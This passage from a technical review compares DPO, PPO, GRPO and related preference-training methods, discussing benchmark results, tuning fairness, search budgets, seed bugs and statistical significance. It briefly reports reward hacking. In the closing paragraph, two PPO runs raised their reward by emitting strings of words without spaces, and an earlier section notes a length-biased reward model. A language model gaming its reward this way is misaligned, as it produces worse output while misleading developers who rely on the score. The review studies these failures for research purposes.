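| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Math500 consists of competition maths problems. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval both use a language model to judge answers to user requests. Here, GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard answers and an older version of GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval ones.

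Online training improved DPO on all three measures, by 5.0 points on Math500, 29.9 on AlpacaEval and 12.2 on Arena-Hard. Switching from online DPO to GRPO had a smaller and less consistent effect, with changes of −0.6, −7.9 and +3.9 points. The 0.6-point difference on maths is within the margin of error. Raising GRPO's group size from four responses to eight had a larger effect, improving its maths accuracy from 55.7% to 58.1%.

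GRPO learns from every response in a group, while DPO normally uses two. To test whether this mattered, the team paired every correct maths answer with every incorrect one and averaged the DPO losses. This made no substantial difference, and neither did adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss. With fresh samples and a reliable reward, the exact form of the loss seems to matter little on this task.

Samples did not have to come from the current model. On maths, updating the generating model every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as updating it at every step. On dialogue, an interval of 100 steps was too unstable, but intervals of 5 and 10 worked well. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO also worked nearly as well with older samples. When they generated 512 responses at a time instead of 64, so that the model took eight training steps on each batch, the average score fell only from 61.7 to 61.1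 and training time dropped from 60 hours to 12. The time saved may therefore be worth a small loss in quality.

The runs by Lanchantin and colleagues differed in more than one factor. On maths, online DPO used a reference policy that was updated along with the model. When they froze it, responses could shrink to almost nothing and the reward fell. GRPO and offline DPO kept a frozen reference, and GRPO's KL penalty was much weaker. On dialogue, all the methods had a frozen reference, which makes that comparison cleaner. However, the reward model favoured long answers, and responses grew longer during online training. Some of the gain on AlpacaEval could come from this bias, although the benchmark's score corrects for length.

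### Dividing up the gap

These experiments suggest that fresh sampling accounts for most of the gap between offline DPO and online training on dialogue. With the reward source fixed, fresh samples brought large gains on both dialogue benchmarks, while replacing the DPO loss with GRPO's helped on one and hurt on the other. In the shuffling experiment, old samples lost most of their value even with the same labels, which supports this explanation. The explanation also fits Xu and colleagues' finding that iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap to PPO on HH-RLHF.

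The reward model's effect is harder to isolate, because training needs labels for fresh responses faster than people can supply them. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, a preference model added little when it was used only to label a fixed set of responses. It seems to help mainly by making fresh sampling possible. But an outside reward model such as Athene also adds new information about preferences, and in a comparison with ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, the effect of that information would be mistaken for an effect of the algorithm.

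There is much less evidence about the actor-critic part of PPO. GRPO has no critic, so its near-tie with online DPO does not test whether a critic helps. PPO had a critic in the length tasks and still did worse than online DPO. It beat iterative DPO on HH-RLHF, but not necessarily because of its critic. A direct test would give PPO and online DPO the same reward model, prompts and number of samples, and compare them at equal KL divergence.

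The evidence is weakest for code. PPO's 2.9-point coding lead over DPO in Ivison and colleagues' study reflects fresh sampling as well as every other difference between the two methods. The maths results are the closest guide, since a program can check maths answers much as tests check code. In those results, DPO matched GRPO once it had fresh samples. If the same holds for code, the wide gap between PPO and iterative DPO on CodeContests may come more from PPO's extra samples than from its algorithm. The comparison is imperfect because Llama 3.1 could already solve nearly half of the Math500 problems before training, whereas on hard programming problems DPO often has no correct answer to learn from.

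## How much each method was tuned

PPO's lead on code depends on a few implementation choices, without which PPO loses to iterative DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* tests this in an ablation that starts with plain PPO, using batches of 64 responses, and adds three techniques one after another. In the table below, the HH-RLHF column gives the average score from the OpenAssistant reward model, and the APPS columns give the share of problems solved within five attempts. The HH-RLHF runs used Llama 2 7B, and the APPS runs used Code Llama 34B.

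| Training | HH-RLHF | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Plain PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference policy | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |

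Plain PPO cut the SFT model's score on introductory problems by more than half, and it scored below iterative DPO at all three levels of difficulty. Adding advantage normalisation alone put PPO ahead at all three, so a team that tested only plain PPO would have reported the opposite ranking.

Nothing similar happened on dialogue. Plain PPO already beat iterative DPO on HH-RLHF, and the three techniques together added only 0.012 to its score.

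### What the three techniques do

Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch mean from each advantage and divides by the batch's standard deviation. In these experiments, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Suppose one program in a batch of four passes. If the critic predicts 2.5 for each program, the advantages are 7.5, −2.5, −2.5 and −2.5. If it predicts 6 instead, they are 4, −6, −6 and −6, and the update mostly pushes probabilities down. Subtracting the mean gives 7.5 and three values of −2.5 in both cases, which removes any error that is the same for every program. Without normalisation, such an error only adds noise to the update, but with rewards as large as 10 it can add a lot. This may be why normalisation mattered so much more on code than on dialogue.

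Large batches also reduce noise. Xu and colleagues used 512 responses per batch in their main runs, which makes the average update about 2.8 times less noisy than with 64. The difference is greater on hard problems. If 2% of programs pass, a batch of 64 contains no correct program 27% of the time, while a batch of 512 almost always contains at least one. A batch without a correct program is especially harmful after normalisation, because its advantages differ only through the critic's errors and the KL penalties, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies these differences.

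The third technique is the moving reference policy described earlier, which the code updates after each step:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\alpha$ is a small number. Xu and colleagues argue that a frozen reference can keep the model too close to the SFT model on hard tasks.

They say large batches helped most, but in their own results normalisation accounts for 20.1 of the 26.4 points that PPO gained on introductory problems. They added each technique on top of the earlier ones, so large batches might have helped more if they had come first.

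Normalisation applies only to methods that compute advantages, but a moving reference policy can be used without PPO. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes the same gradual update for any method that keeps a model close to a reference policy, along with a version that fully replaces the reference after a set number of steps. In Xu and colleagues' SafeRLHF runs, iterative DPO did something similar to full replacement, using the newest model as its reference in each round. Plain DPO kept a frozen reference throughout, so it could not benefit from a moving one, which added 2.1 points to PPO on introductory problems.

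### The search for DPO's settings

For DPO, the same team fixed the learning rate at $10^{-6}$ and $\beta$ at 0.1, tried several batch sizes, and reported the best result. They trained for two epochs on dialogue and one on code, where performance had already deteriorated by the end of that epoch.

They also ran a separate test of $\beta$ for both methods.

| $\beta$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
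| PPO, HH-RLHF | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| DPO, HH-RLHF | n/a | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |
| PPO, APPS (13B model) | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| Iterative DPO, APPS (13B model) | n/a | 12.6% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

DPO's scores hardly change with $\beta$ over this range, which suggests that a poor choice of $\beta$ did not cause its low scores. PPO is more sensitive on dialogue, where its HH-RLHF score falls to 0.629 at $\beta = 0.2$, below iterative DPO's 0.678. So the ranking of PPO and iterative DPO on dialogue can also depend on one setting, though a different one from those that mattered on code.

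But the test covers a narrow range and doesn't vary the learning rate. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models with many combinations of the two settings. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination was about 295 Elo points above the worst, equivalent to winning 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's total improvement over the SFT model was smaller, at 176 points, or 73.3% of comparisons. The worst combinations left the model below its SFT starting point, so those runs alone would make DPO look harmful.

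The best settings also depended on the data. On one preference dataset, the best $\beta$ by average benchmark score was 0.01 at every model size, a tenth of the value that Xu and colleagues used. When Mahadik and colleagues repeated nine of the combinations on UltraFeedback, the combination that was best on the first dataset was the worst of the nine for their two largest models. This makes it risky to use the same learning rate for both safety dialogues and competitive programming, as Xu and colleagues did.

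Their learning rate of $10^{-6}$ is not unusual, since it is within the range that Mahadik and colleagues explored. But on CodeContests the DPO model wrote many meaningless code snippets and solved no problems. Either too high a learning rate or training on a fixed dataset of other people's programs can cause this kind of failure. A few runs with lower learning rates would have helped distinguish these explanations.

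### A benchmark that ranked PPO lower

A much larger search produced results unfavourable to PPO. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, using over 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. All the runs started from 2-billion-parameter Gemma models already trained for the task, which was either summarising Reddit posts or answering prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. A 2-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses on both tasks, and a second set of summarisation runs instead used a simple rule that combined word overlap with a length penalty.

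The team tuned each algorithm over a grid of three settings with three values each, 27 combinations in all. The grid used the same values for every algorithm for two of the settings, the learning rate ($10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$) and the weight on the KL penalty (0.05, 0.1 or 0.3). The third setting was specific to the algorithm, and the team chose it after talking to the methods' original authors. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared each algorithm's best responses with those of the SFT model on 200 prompts.

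| Algorithm | Win rate, summarisation | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

PPO's win rate was about 10 points below online DPO's on both tasks. With 200 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the true gap on either task could be a good deal smaller or larger. But the gap was similar on both tasks, and REINFORCE with baseline and GRPO beat PPO by similar margins.

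Spangher and colleagues conclude that PPO's limits on each update, combined with a KL penalty, restrict the model too much. This is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' claim that PPO performs best in every case.

### Why the two rankings disagree

Much of the conflict arises because papers use the name "DPO" for both online and offline versions of the method. Spangher and colleagues used an online version that collected new preferences during training, while Xu and colleagues' main DPO runs were offline, using a fixed dataset. PPO can beat offline DPO and still lose to online DPO, as it did on Tajwar and colleagues' tasks that rewarded short responses.

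The third setting also suited some algorithms better than others. For PPO, it was the sampling temperature, with values of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. If one token is 100 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is only 10 times as likely at 2. Two-thirds of the PPO configurations therefore trained on text more random than the model would normally write. Xu and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 and sampled only from the 200 most likely tokens. For online DPO, the third setting was an extra weight that keeps the model close to the SFT model, with values of 0, 0.1 and 0.5. This weight cannot be the usual $\beta$, because with $\beta = 0$ the DPO loss is always $\log 2$ and the model learns nothing.

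Spangher and colleagues' grid left out all three techniques from the PPO ablation. Those techniques were decisive on code but made almost no difference on HH-RLHF. The omission would be a serious flaw in a coding benchmark, but Spangher and colleagues tested no code, so it is a weaker objection here and probably doesn't explain PPO's poor results. They did vary the KL coefficient, which was the setting that mattered for PPO on dialogue. The grid also left out other parts of PPO that might matter more for a 2-billion-parameter model, such as the critic's learning rate or the number of updates per batch.

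Some of the best values lie at the edge of the grid, so the true optimum may lie outside it. The lowest learning rate worked best on every task for online DPO, GRPO and both versions of REINFORCE, and on two of three for PPO. PPO's best summarisation runs used the highest temperature, 2.0, although the paper's general advice is to keep temperatures low. Some edge results are inevitable, because two of the three values tried for each setting are edges. Mahadik and colleagues recommend extending the range whenever the best value is at an edge, but their own best $\beta$ of 0.01 was the lowest they tried on that dataset.

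The search was also less uniform than described. Several algorithms, including IPO, have a best learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is not among the three values listed. The actor-critic method had only two values for its third setting, which leaves it 18 combinations. A full grid for seventeen algorithms on three combinations of task and reward needs 1,377 runs, well under half of the total. It is unclear how the remaining runs were divided, so the equal budgets stated in the design are not fully documented.

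### Why the best run is a biased measure

Most comparisons report the best run of each method, which tends to improve with more attempts even if the method stays the same. If two methods are equally good and their scores follow the same normal distribution, each method's expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean, depends only on its number of runs.

| Number of runs | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
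|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 0 | 0.85 | 1.49 | 2.00 |

If one method gets 27 runs and the other gets 3, the first has an expected lead of 1.15 standard deviations. It will win 90% of such comparisons, because each of the 30 runs is equally likely to be the best and 27 are its own. If the standard deviation across settings is one benchmark point, the expected lead is 1.15 points, which is larger than the 0.7 points by which PPO beat DPO on average in Ivison and colleagues' study.

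How much of this lead is real depends on why the scores vary. If better settings cause the higher scores, the winning model really is better, though the gain comes from a longer search. If the variation comes from random seeds or a small test set, the lead disappears on new prompts. If half of the variance is noise, about half of the lead remains.

Unequal searches are common even in comparisons intended to be fair. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a two-stage search meant to ensure fairness and efficiency. The first stage tries seven configurations for DPO and twelve for SimPO, a reward-free method that uses no reference policy and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. SimPO has more configurations because it has two hyperparameters of its own, while DPO has one. The second stage tries the same four learning rates with each method's two best configurations.

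Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, criticise the cruder practice of comparing a carefully tuned new method with a baseline at its default settings. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF pairs, tested it on HH-RLHF prompts, and tuned DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised version of DPO. At their best settings the three methods scored about the same, and DPO won 47.5% of direct comparisons with SimPO. DPO's win rate fell to 44.3% when they instead compared the runs at each method's 75th percentile. Many DPO runs had failed to improve on the SFT model.

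SimPO had 24 combinations of its own settings and DPO had five, so SimPO had more chances of a lucky best run. Using the 75th percentile also reduces this advantage, because extra runs raise the expected maximum but don't systematically raise a percentile. A percentile still depends on the range of settings, though, and a team could make any method look fragile by including unreasonable values.

The score used to choose the best run matters as well as the number of runs. Mahadik and colleagues found that choosing DPO settings by the lowest validation loss gave chat results that were, on average, more than halfway from the best configuration to the worst. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for chat was a fifth of the best one for fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning. Xu and colleagues chose the PPO checkpoints with the highest reward or the most solved problems on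 validation data. A DPO run chosen by its loss would be at a disadvantage against these checkpoints even with the same number of trials.

### Plotting the expected best score

The standard remedy is to report how the best score grows with the size of the search. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed how to do this without any extra training. A team tries random settings and keeps every score. For each score $v$, let $\hat{P}(V \le v)$ be the share of runs that scored $v$ or less. The best of $n$ runs is at most $v$ only if all $n$ of them are, which has probability $\hat{P}(V \le v)^n$. The expected best score is therefore

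$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\big)$$

In an invented example, two methods get five runs each. Method A is steady, scoring 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62. Method B is sensitive to its settings, scoring 30, 45, 60, 64 and 66.

| Runs in the search | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 53.0 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 60.3 |
| 3 | 61.2 | 63.0 |
| 5 | 61.6 | 64.9 |

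A is the better choice for a developer who can do only one or two runs, and B is better for one who can do three or more. A table of best scores would show only that B scored 66 and A scored 62.

Dodge and colleagues found cases where the best method depended on the size of the search. In a sentiment classification task with 50 runs per method, logistic regression did better than a neural network in searches of fewer than 10 runs but worse in larger ones. They also compared three ways of representing words, measuring the search in hours. The simplest did best with less than two hours, a pretrained network with frozen weights did best between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning that network did best with ten days.

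The curve is an estimate, and researchers have disagreed about how to calculate it. In the table above, method B's expected best after five runs is 64.9, although one of its five runs scored 66. The formula assumes runs are drawn with replacement, so a sample of five can leave out the best one, and the estimates tend to be too low. Tang, Lee and colleagues pointed out this bias in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) and derived an unbiased alternative. A reply, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. This suggests that low variance matters more here than low bias.

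Sampling error is a bigger problem than the choice of formula. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) took different samples of 25 runs from the same experiment and found that whether the resulting curves showed one type of network ever beating another depended on the sample. They developed confidence bands that cover the whole curve, and treat the evidence as strong only when two methods' bands are separate over a substantial part of the curve.

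Such curves take a lot of compute in preference training, because every point requires a full training run. Ahrabian and colleagues spent about 86,000 GPU hours on three reward-free methods and one model. In Mahadik and colleagues' study, the ranking of configurations after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on the model. A team could therefore save compute by starting many runs and stopping the weakest about a third of the way through. The formula also assumes random search, so it does not apply directly to a grid or to settings that a researcher adjusted by hand.

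### Equal in what respect?

A comparison can give two methods the same settings, number of trials, compute, labels or number of samples. These conditions usually conflict, and each tends to favour a different kind of method.

| Held equal | Tends to favour |
|---|---|
| Settings | The method that the settings came from |
| Trials | Methods with expensive runs, or with few settings to tune |
| Compute | Methods with cheap runs |
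| Human labels | Methods that can label new responses with a reward model |
| Samples | Methods that learn from failures as well as successes |

Using the same settings for every method rarely makes a comparison fair. *KTO* (2024) introduces a reward-free method that needs only single responses marked as good or bad. KTO's best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, yet most of the paper's experiments use DPO's default learning rate for every method, to make an "apples-to-apples comparison". This puts KTO at a disadvantage, which makes its wins over DPO stronger evidence and its losses weaker evidence. A shared learning rate would cause the same problem when comparing PPO with DPO, since Xu and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for PPO's language model as for DPO.

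The choice between equal trials and equal compute can matter even more for PPO and DPO. In Ivison and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs, DPO took nine hours, while PPO took three days plus ten hours for the reward model. 27 DPO runs would take 243 hours, which is enough time for one reward model and three PPO runs. Equal compute would recreate the 27-to-3 search described above, and DPO would have an expected lead of 1.15 standard deviations if the two methods were equally good. Equal trials would remove that lead, but PPO would use about eight times as much compute. Equal trials can still favour DPO, because 27 runs cover its learning rate and $\beta$ fairly well but only a small part of PPO's much longer list of settings.

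A developer who will train one model many times might accept a long search, while a small team with one machine for a week might care mostly about compute. Neither condition is right for everybody, but researchers have to report which one they used. Lourie and colleagues suggest multiplying the number of trials by the average compute per trial, so that readers can compare methods at their own budget.

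Equal labels leave open how many there are. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compares online and offline DPO for a model that predicts the structure of proteins, with a fixed number of predictions that a scoring function may assess. With 100 scored predictions, the two versions were almost level. With 500, online DPO had a substantial lead, and with 1,000 its average score was 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 throughout. The experiment used a single protein and five seeds, and protein scores are very different from human preferences. Still, it is a clear case in which a team with a small labelling budget would find no difference and a team with a larger one would find a big difference. (KL divergence, which Tang, Guo and colleagues used to compare online and offline training, is one more quantity that an experiment can hold equal.)

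Comparing methods on an equal number of samples is a problem when one method discards part of what it generates. PPO and GRPO learn from failed programs, while a method that trains only on correct answers discards them, so the same number of samples gives the methods very different amounts of text to train on.

### Tuning only the rival

A researcher who expects one method to win can guard against the charge of unequal tuning by giving the other method a larger tuning search. Chaudhry (2026) did this in *Is It RL or Data?*, which compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a method that samples many answers and fine-tunes the model on the correct ones. The task was to filter and transform a range of whole numbers and report a single result, so a program could check every answer. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained through a small set of added weights.

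Chaudhry tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for rejection-sampling fine-tuning in 27 runs, nine for each of three prompt sets. Chaudhry did no tuning runs for GRPO and used a single recipe, taken with small changes from earlier work by Bauer and colleagues. GRPO still did better than rejection-sampling fine-tuning on all three prompt sets, with three seeds each.

| Training prompts | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
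|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy problems | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| 100 problems of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| 73 problems the model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

The model already scored 67.3% before any training, so fine-tuning on correct answers barely helped. If GRPO wins without a hyperparameter search, better tuning should only increase its lead, and the usual concern that the baseline was under-tuned doesn't apply. But if GRPO had lost, it would have been unclear whether the method or the untuned recipe was to blame.

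Before training, Chaudhry also committed to the hypotheses and success criterion for the comparison in the third row of the table. This prevents a researcher from choosing the most flattering comparison afterwards. Chaudhry added the comparisons in the first two rows after seeing the test results.

In this experiment too, the methods were equal on some kinds of budget but not on others. On the easy and mixed prompts, both methods had 19,200 sampled answers. On the mixed prompts, GRPO trained on all of them, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning trained only on the 7,961 that were correct and not duplicates. On the easy prompts, where the model was usually right, fine-tuning processed 47.2 million tokens because of repeated epochs, while GRPO processed 12.4 million. The final training run on the mixed prompts took 7.0 GPU hours for fine-tuning and 27.1 for GRPO. The rest of fine-tuning's search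 took another 22.1 GPU hours, which brought its total to 29.1. GRPO's lead on the mixed prompts therefore holds at equal samples and at roughly equal total compute, but not at equal compute per run.

The design is less conservative than it looks because GRPO's recipe came from a study of GRPO on the same counting task, so its settings may already reflect someone else's search. The count leaves out the earlier trials behind any published recipe.

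The search also covered only two settings of the competing method. On the mixed prompts, only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers came from hard problems, where GRPO gained most, so limiting the number of answers per problem might have helped more than tuning the learning rate. Three rounds of resampling from the improved model raised accuracy by 3.2 points on the 73 selected problems, about 30% of GRPO's lead, even though Chaudhry did not tune this version separately.

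The nine configurations in the sweep for the mixed prompts scored between 57% and 67% on 100 validation problems. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of nearly 5 points, so picking the top one was partly luck. But no combination of learning rate and epochs stood out from the rest, so a slightly different choice is unlikely to have closed a gap of 9 points.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, unlike DPO, never lowers the probability of a bad answer, so these results do not settle whether GRPO or PPO beats DPO. The same design could easily be used to test that. Xu and colleagues did nearly the reverse on code, where they gave PPO, the winning method, three added techniques and up to 16 epochs, but kept DPO at a single learning rate. Comparing their final PPO recipe with 27 configurations of iterative DPO, which would vary the learning rate and the number of samples per problem among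 other settings, would test PPO much harder.

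## Whether rankings hold across model sizes, tasks and seeds

Most of the comparisons so far used one or two base models, and many trained each configuration only once. If the ranking changes with model size, task or random seed, a result from one testbed is weak evidence about the methods in general.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested this with about 240 training runs on four sizes of Qwen 2.5. The models learned to solve the school maths problems in GSM8K. SFT used reference solutions, the reward-free methods used pairs of the model's own answers, and SGRPO, an online version of GRPO, sampled new answers during training. All the methods used the same codebase, learning rate and number of epochs. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test set.

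| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | n/a | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | n/a | n/a |

Excluding SGRPO, SimPO ranked last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B. SFT fell from first at 1.5B to last at 7B. Between 1.5B and 7B, nine of the ten pairs among SFT and the four reward-free methods changed order, all except IPO and KTO.

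Li ran no online method at 3B or 7B, so this reversal is not evidence about how reward-based training compares with reward-free training. At the sizes where Li ran both SGRPO and DPO, SGRPO trailed by 1.5 points at 0.5B and led by 8.9 points at 1.5B. That lead depends on the version of GRPO. GSPO, a variant that works on whole responses instead of single tokens, reached 39.6% at 1.5B after one epoch, 9.5 points below DPO. Another variant, CISPO, collapsed to 5.2%.

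Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and trained the smaller models in full, so the training technique changed along with model size. To check whether this mattered, Li also used LoRA at 3B and found almost no difference. The check is less convincing because some of the scores match exactly, which is surprising for two different ways of training. SimPO scored 6.90% both ways, and SFT scored 18.04% in both its first full run and its LoRA run.

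### The effect of answer format

GSM8K scores depend on how the marking software finds the answer. Strict marking, which Li's main results use, accepts a number only in a prescribed format, while flexible marking accepts one from anywhere in the response. At 3B, the starting model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% under flexible marking, so it usually had the right answer in the wrong format. SFT and DPO seem to improve this model under strict marking, but they lowered its flexible score by about 19 and 20 points respectively.

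The next table uses Li's original runs, so the figures at 1.5B differ slightly from those above.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7% | 55.6% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 51.2% | 49.8% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.4% | 52.3% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.7% | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 43.1% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under flexible marking, SimPO falls from first to fourth at 7B. The flexible rule in the standard software picks the last number in a response, so SimPO's flexible score may be lower than its strict score because its model gives a correct answer and then keeps writing. This is more likely than Li's explanation, unusually good formatting, which alone would make the two scores equal. If the model did keep writing after correct answers, it solved at least 85.8% of the problems, but DPO's model solved at least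 85.0%, and a gap of 0.8 points on 1,319 problems is within chance.

Part of the reversal survives both kinds of marking. SFT still goes from first to last, and DPO still overtakes IPO and KTO.

### SimPO's settings

SimPO's poor results at small sizes may come from its settings. Write $\ell(y)$ for the average log-probability per token of a response. SimPO's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)] - \gamma\big)$$

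where $\gamma$ is a target margin. Li used $\beta = 0.1$, the same value as for DPO, and $\gamma = 0.5$. To reach the margin, the gap between the two averages has to be $0.5/0.1 = 5$, so the preferred response must be about 148 times as likely per token as the dispreferred one. Meng, Xia and Chen, who introduced SimPO, used $\beta$ values of 2.0 or 2.5 in their main experiments. With $\beta = 2.5$ and the same $\gamma$, the preferred response needs to be only 1.2 times as likely per token.

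DPO can use a small $\beta$ because it sums log-ratios over the whole response, while SimPO divides by length. With an unreachable margin, the loss keeps pushing the two responses apart, and SimPO has no reference policy to limit how far the model moves. Li's 0.5B run fits this account, since its validation loss stayed high and flat. The paper describes its variants as running at their published defaults, but SimPO's $\beta$ was not.

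By contrast, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes SimPO as consistently better than DPO and recommends it as the default for most developers. Without a search over $\beta$, a developer can't safely assume that either this ranking or Li's, which puts SimPO last at small sizes, will hold for a new model.

### Twenty variants and the Bonferroni correction

Li also trained DPO and 19 related methods at 1.5B, with five seeds each. Testing so many methods makes a false positive more likely. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two methods are equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. If all 19 methods were exactly as good as DPO, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%.

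The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/19 = 0.0026$. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the overall risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5%. The tests here are related because every comparison uses the same DPO runs, but the bound still holds.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
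|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| DPO | 49.8% | n/a | n/a |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning, and DPOP is a reweighted form of DPO. Both count as improvements only without the correction. After correction, only SimPO differs significantly from DPO, and it performs worse.

Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains, but the experiment could not have reliably detected moderate ones. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. With five runs each and the corrected threshold, a variant with the same spread would need a true lead of nearly 8 points to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. Taken alone, ORPO's lead has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points. The result gives good reason to doubt any single claim that a new variant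 beats DPO, but it is weak evidence that all the methods perform equally well.

The same caution applies to comparisons of PPO and DPO. Ivison and colleagues compare the two on five datasets and six categories, which gives 30 separate differences. Singling out one of them, such as PPO's advantage in coding on Nectar, would require a significance threshold of about 0.0017.

### From GSM8K to other tasks

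At 1.5B parameters, the gap between the best and worst trained models on GSM8K was 19.3 points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it was 0.54 points, and on three tests of general reasoning it averaged 0.47 points. SimPO rose from last on GSM8K to second on MATH, and SGRPO fell from first to fourth.

These changes of rank mean very little. MATH has 5,000 problems, so an accuracy of 27% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the whole spread. Li trained every model on GSM8K alone, and on the general tests all of the trained models stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model, so training had too little effect there to distinguish the methods. The experiment shows that gains on GSM8K did not carry over to other tasks. Li did not test whether the ranking would change after training on MATH, or how the methods rank on dialogue or code.

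SimPO also accounts for much of the spread on GSM8K. Without it, the range is 8.9 points.

### What the random seed can change

A random seed determines the random parts of a training run, such as the order of the examples. Li found after the main experiments that the code had never passed the seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the data. The component used seed 0 every time, so the repeated runs of SFT and most reward-free methods were identical. DPO at 1.5B, for example, scored exactly 51.18% three times, which could be mistaken for stability across seeds.

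After fixing the bug, Li retrained SFT and the four reward-free methods at 1.5B with three working seeds. Their order stayed the same, but DPO's average fell by 2.1 points and SimPO's by 4.8. At 3B, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li did not rerun the methods at 7B, where SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points under strict marking, about half the difference between the two DPO runs at 3B.

In the experiment with 20 variants, twelve each ended training with exactly the same loss on all five seeds, as the bug would cause, yet every variant's accuracy varied between seeds. Li generated answers by always taking the most likely token, so identical models should have had identical scores. The source of the variation is unclear, which makes the p-values harder to trust.

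The more scores vary between runs, the more runs a comparison needs. DPO's standard deviation at 1.5B was 0.6 points in the corrected runs and 2.3 in the experiment with 20 variants. An 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference at the usual 5% significance threshold would require about seven runs per method in the first case and about 80 in the second.

PPO can vary far more than this. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an OpenAI pipeline for summarising Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds per size and the same learning rate throughout. GPT-3.5 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Larger models did better, and the best 6.9B model won nearly 80% of its comparisons.

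Two of the 1B runs had win rates below 20%. Both scored higher than the other runs on PPO's objective, even after subtracting the KL penalty, by writing long strings of words without spaces. They used the same settings as the other 1B runs, so a team that ran only one seed could have reported either a working PPO pipeline or a broken one.

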